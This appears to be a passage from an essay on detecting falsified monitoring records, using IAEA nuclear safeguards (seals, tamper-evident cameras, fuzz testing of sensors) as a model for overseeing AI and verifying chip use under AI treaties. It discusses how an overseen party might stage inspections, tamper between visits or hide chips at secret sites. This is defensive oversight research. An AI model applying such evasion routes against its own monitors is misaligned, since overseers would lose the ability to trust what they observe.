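Nuclear inspectors have long assumed that the party they oversee might falsify the record. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Its cameras and radiation sensors are inside facilities that the inspected state controls, often with no inspector present for months.

*Containment and Surveillance* (2008), from the European safeguards research association ESARDA, requires that inspectors be able to recognise falsified data. It concludes that authentication must include some way to show tampering with the equipment. Detecting falsification is a weaker requirement than preventing it, but more realistic, because a state may have great resources and plenty of time alone with the equipment.

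The IAEA has described a network of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and 23,000 seals. An inspector attaches a seal to a closed container, and an intact seal on the next visit is evidence that nobody has opened the container in between. The seal does not measure the material inside. The newer cameras protect their data with three layers of cryptography and sit in housings that reveal tampering. According to the IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*, the housings also record details of any tampering. Inspectors use laser scanners to compare rooms with earlier scans and with the building plans that the state submitted.

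Some of this equipment protects the stage before digitisation, where cryptography can't help. In areas of high radiation, the IAEA may have to use analogue cameras that can't sign their video. *Use of Specialized Security Techniques to Enhance the Authenticity of Surveillance Data* (2014) describes a chip that monitors the camera's wiring for changes in real time. The chip, which was in tests from 2013, would help to reveal a cut or added connection, but it wouldn't address a signal that reaches the camera without altering the wiring.

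Inspectors also need to know whether someone has modified the instrument itself. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) applies a software testing method to radiation detectors used in arms control. Fuzz testing feeds a system many varied inputs, and the differential version looks for unexpected differences in the responses. The method detected representative tampering attempts, particularly in the gamma-ray data stream. It is promising but not yet an established safeguard, since the paper leaves some refinements to future work.

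In the earlier inequality, seals and protected housings raise r, the cost of altering the record, and inspections raise p, the chance of discovery. In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. On these visits, inspectors can compare the record with the material itself, which they can't do through any remote feed.

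Visits also depend on the state's cooperation. In November 2025, five months after military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites, the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities but that full inspections had not resumed. The agency still needed access to the damaged sites, and the status of Iran's enriched uranium was unresolved. Inspectors can't use cameras and seals to determine that status after they lose contact with the material.

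The comparison with AI has limits. Inspectors can weigh and count uranium, and they know in advance what a diversion would look like. An overseer of an AI system may not be able to specify every bad outcome, and the system may act thousands of times between inspections. The method transfers best where the outcome is physical and lasts long enough to check, as with the vaccines in the cold room.

### Monitoring data centres

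Researchers have proposed similar checks for international agreements on AI. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of specialised chips, so inspectors could try to verify how a country uses its chips. They would need to be confident that the chips and any monitoring features built into them are intact.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that inspectors choose a random sample of chips by their identification numbers. The data centre's operator would give them access to those chips, and they would check each one for tampering. Video surveillance of data centres, storage sites and shipments could detect someone modifying chips between visits. The paper recommends inspecting at random times and with short notice, which makes it harder to stage what the inspectors see.

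Sampling works well against large-scale tampering. If a share s of the chips has been modified and inspectors examine n of them, their chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

provided that the data centre is large and the examination always detects a modified chip. With 1 per cent modified, a sample of 300 finds one about 95 per cent of the time, whether the site has 50,000 chips or 500,000. With 0.1 per cent modified, the chance falls to 26 per cent. This is less of a problem for an agreement about very large training runs, since a country would gain little from modifying a few chips.

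The surveillance cameras would need the same protection as those in nuclear facilities, because the data centre's operator controls the room around them. A signature on the video would show that it came from the right camera, and a visit would help confirm that the camera had been watching the right chips.

These inspections cover chips at known locations. If a country kept other chips at a secret site, the sampled chips could all be intact and the video accurate. Inspectors would need other evidence to find the site, and the paper recommends giving them broad authority to interview people and collect tips.
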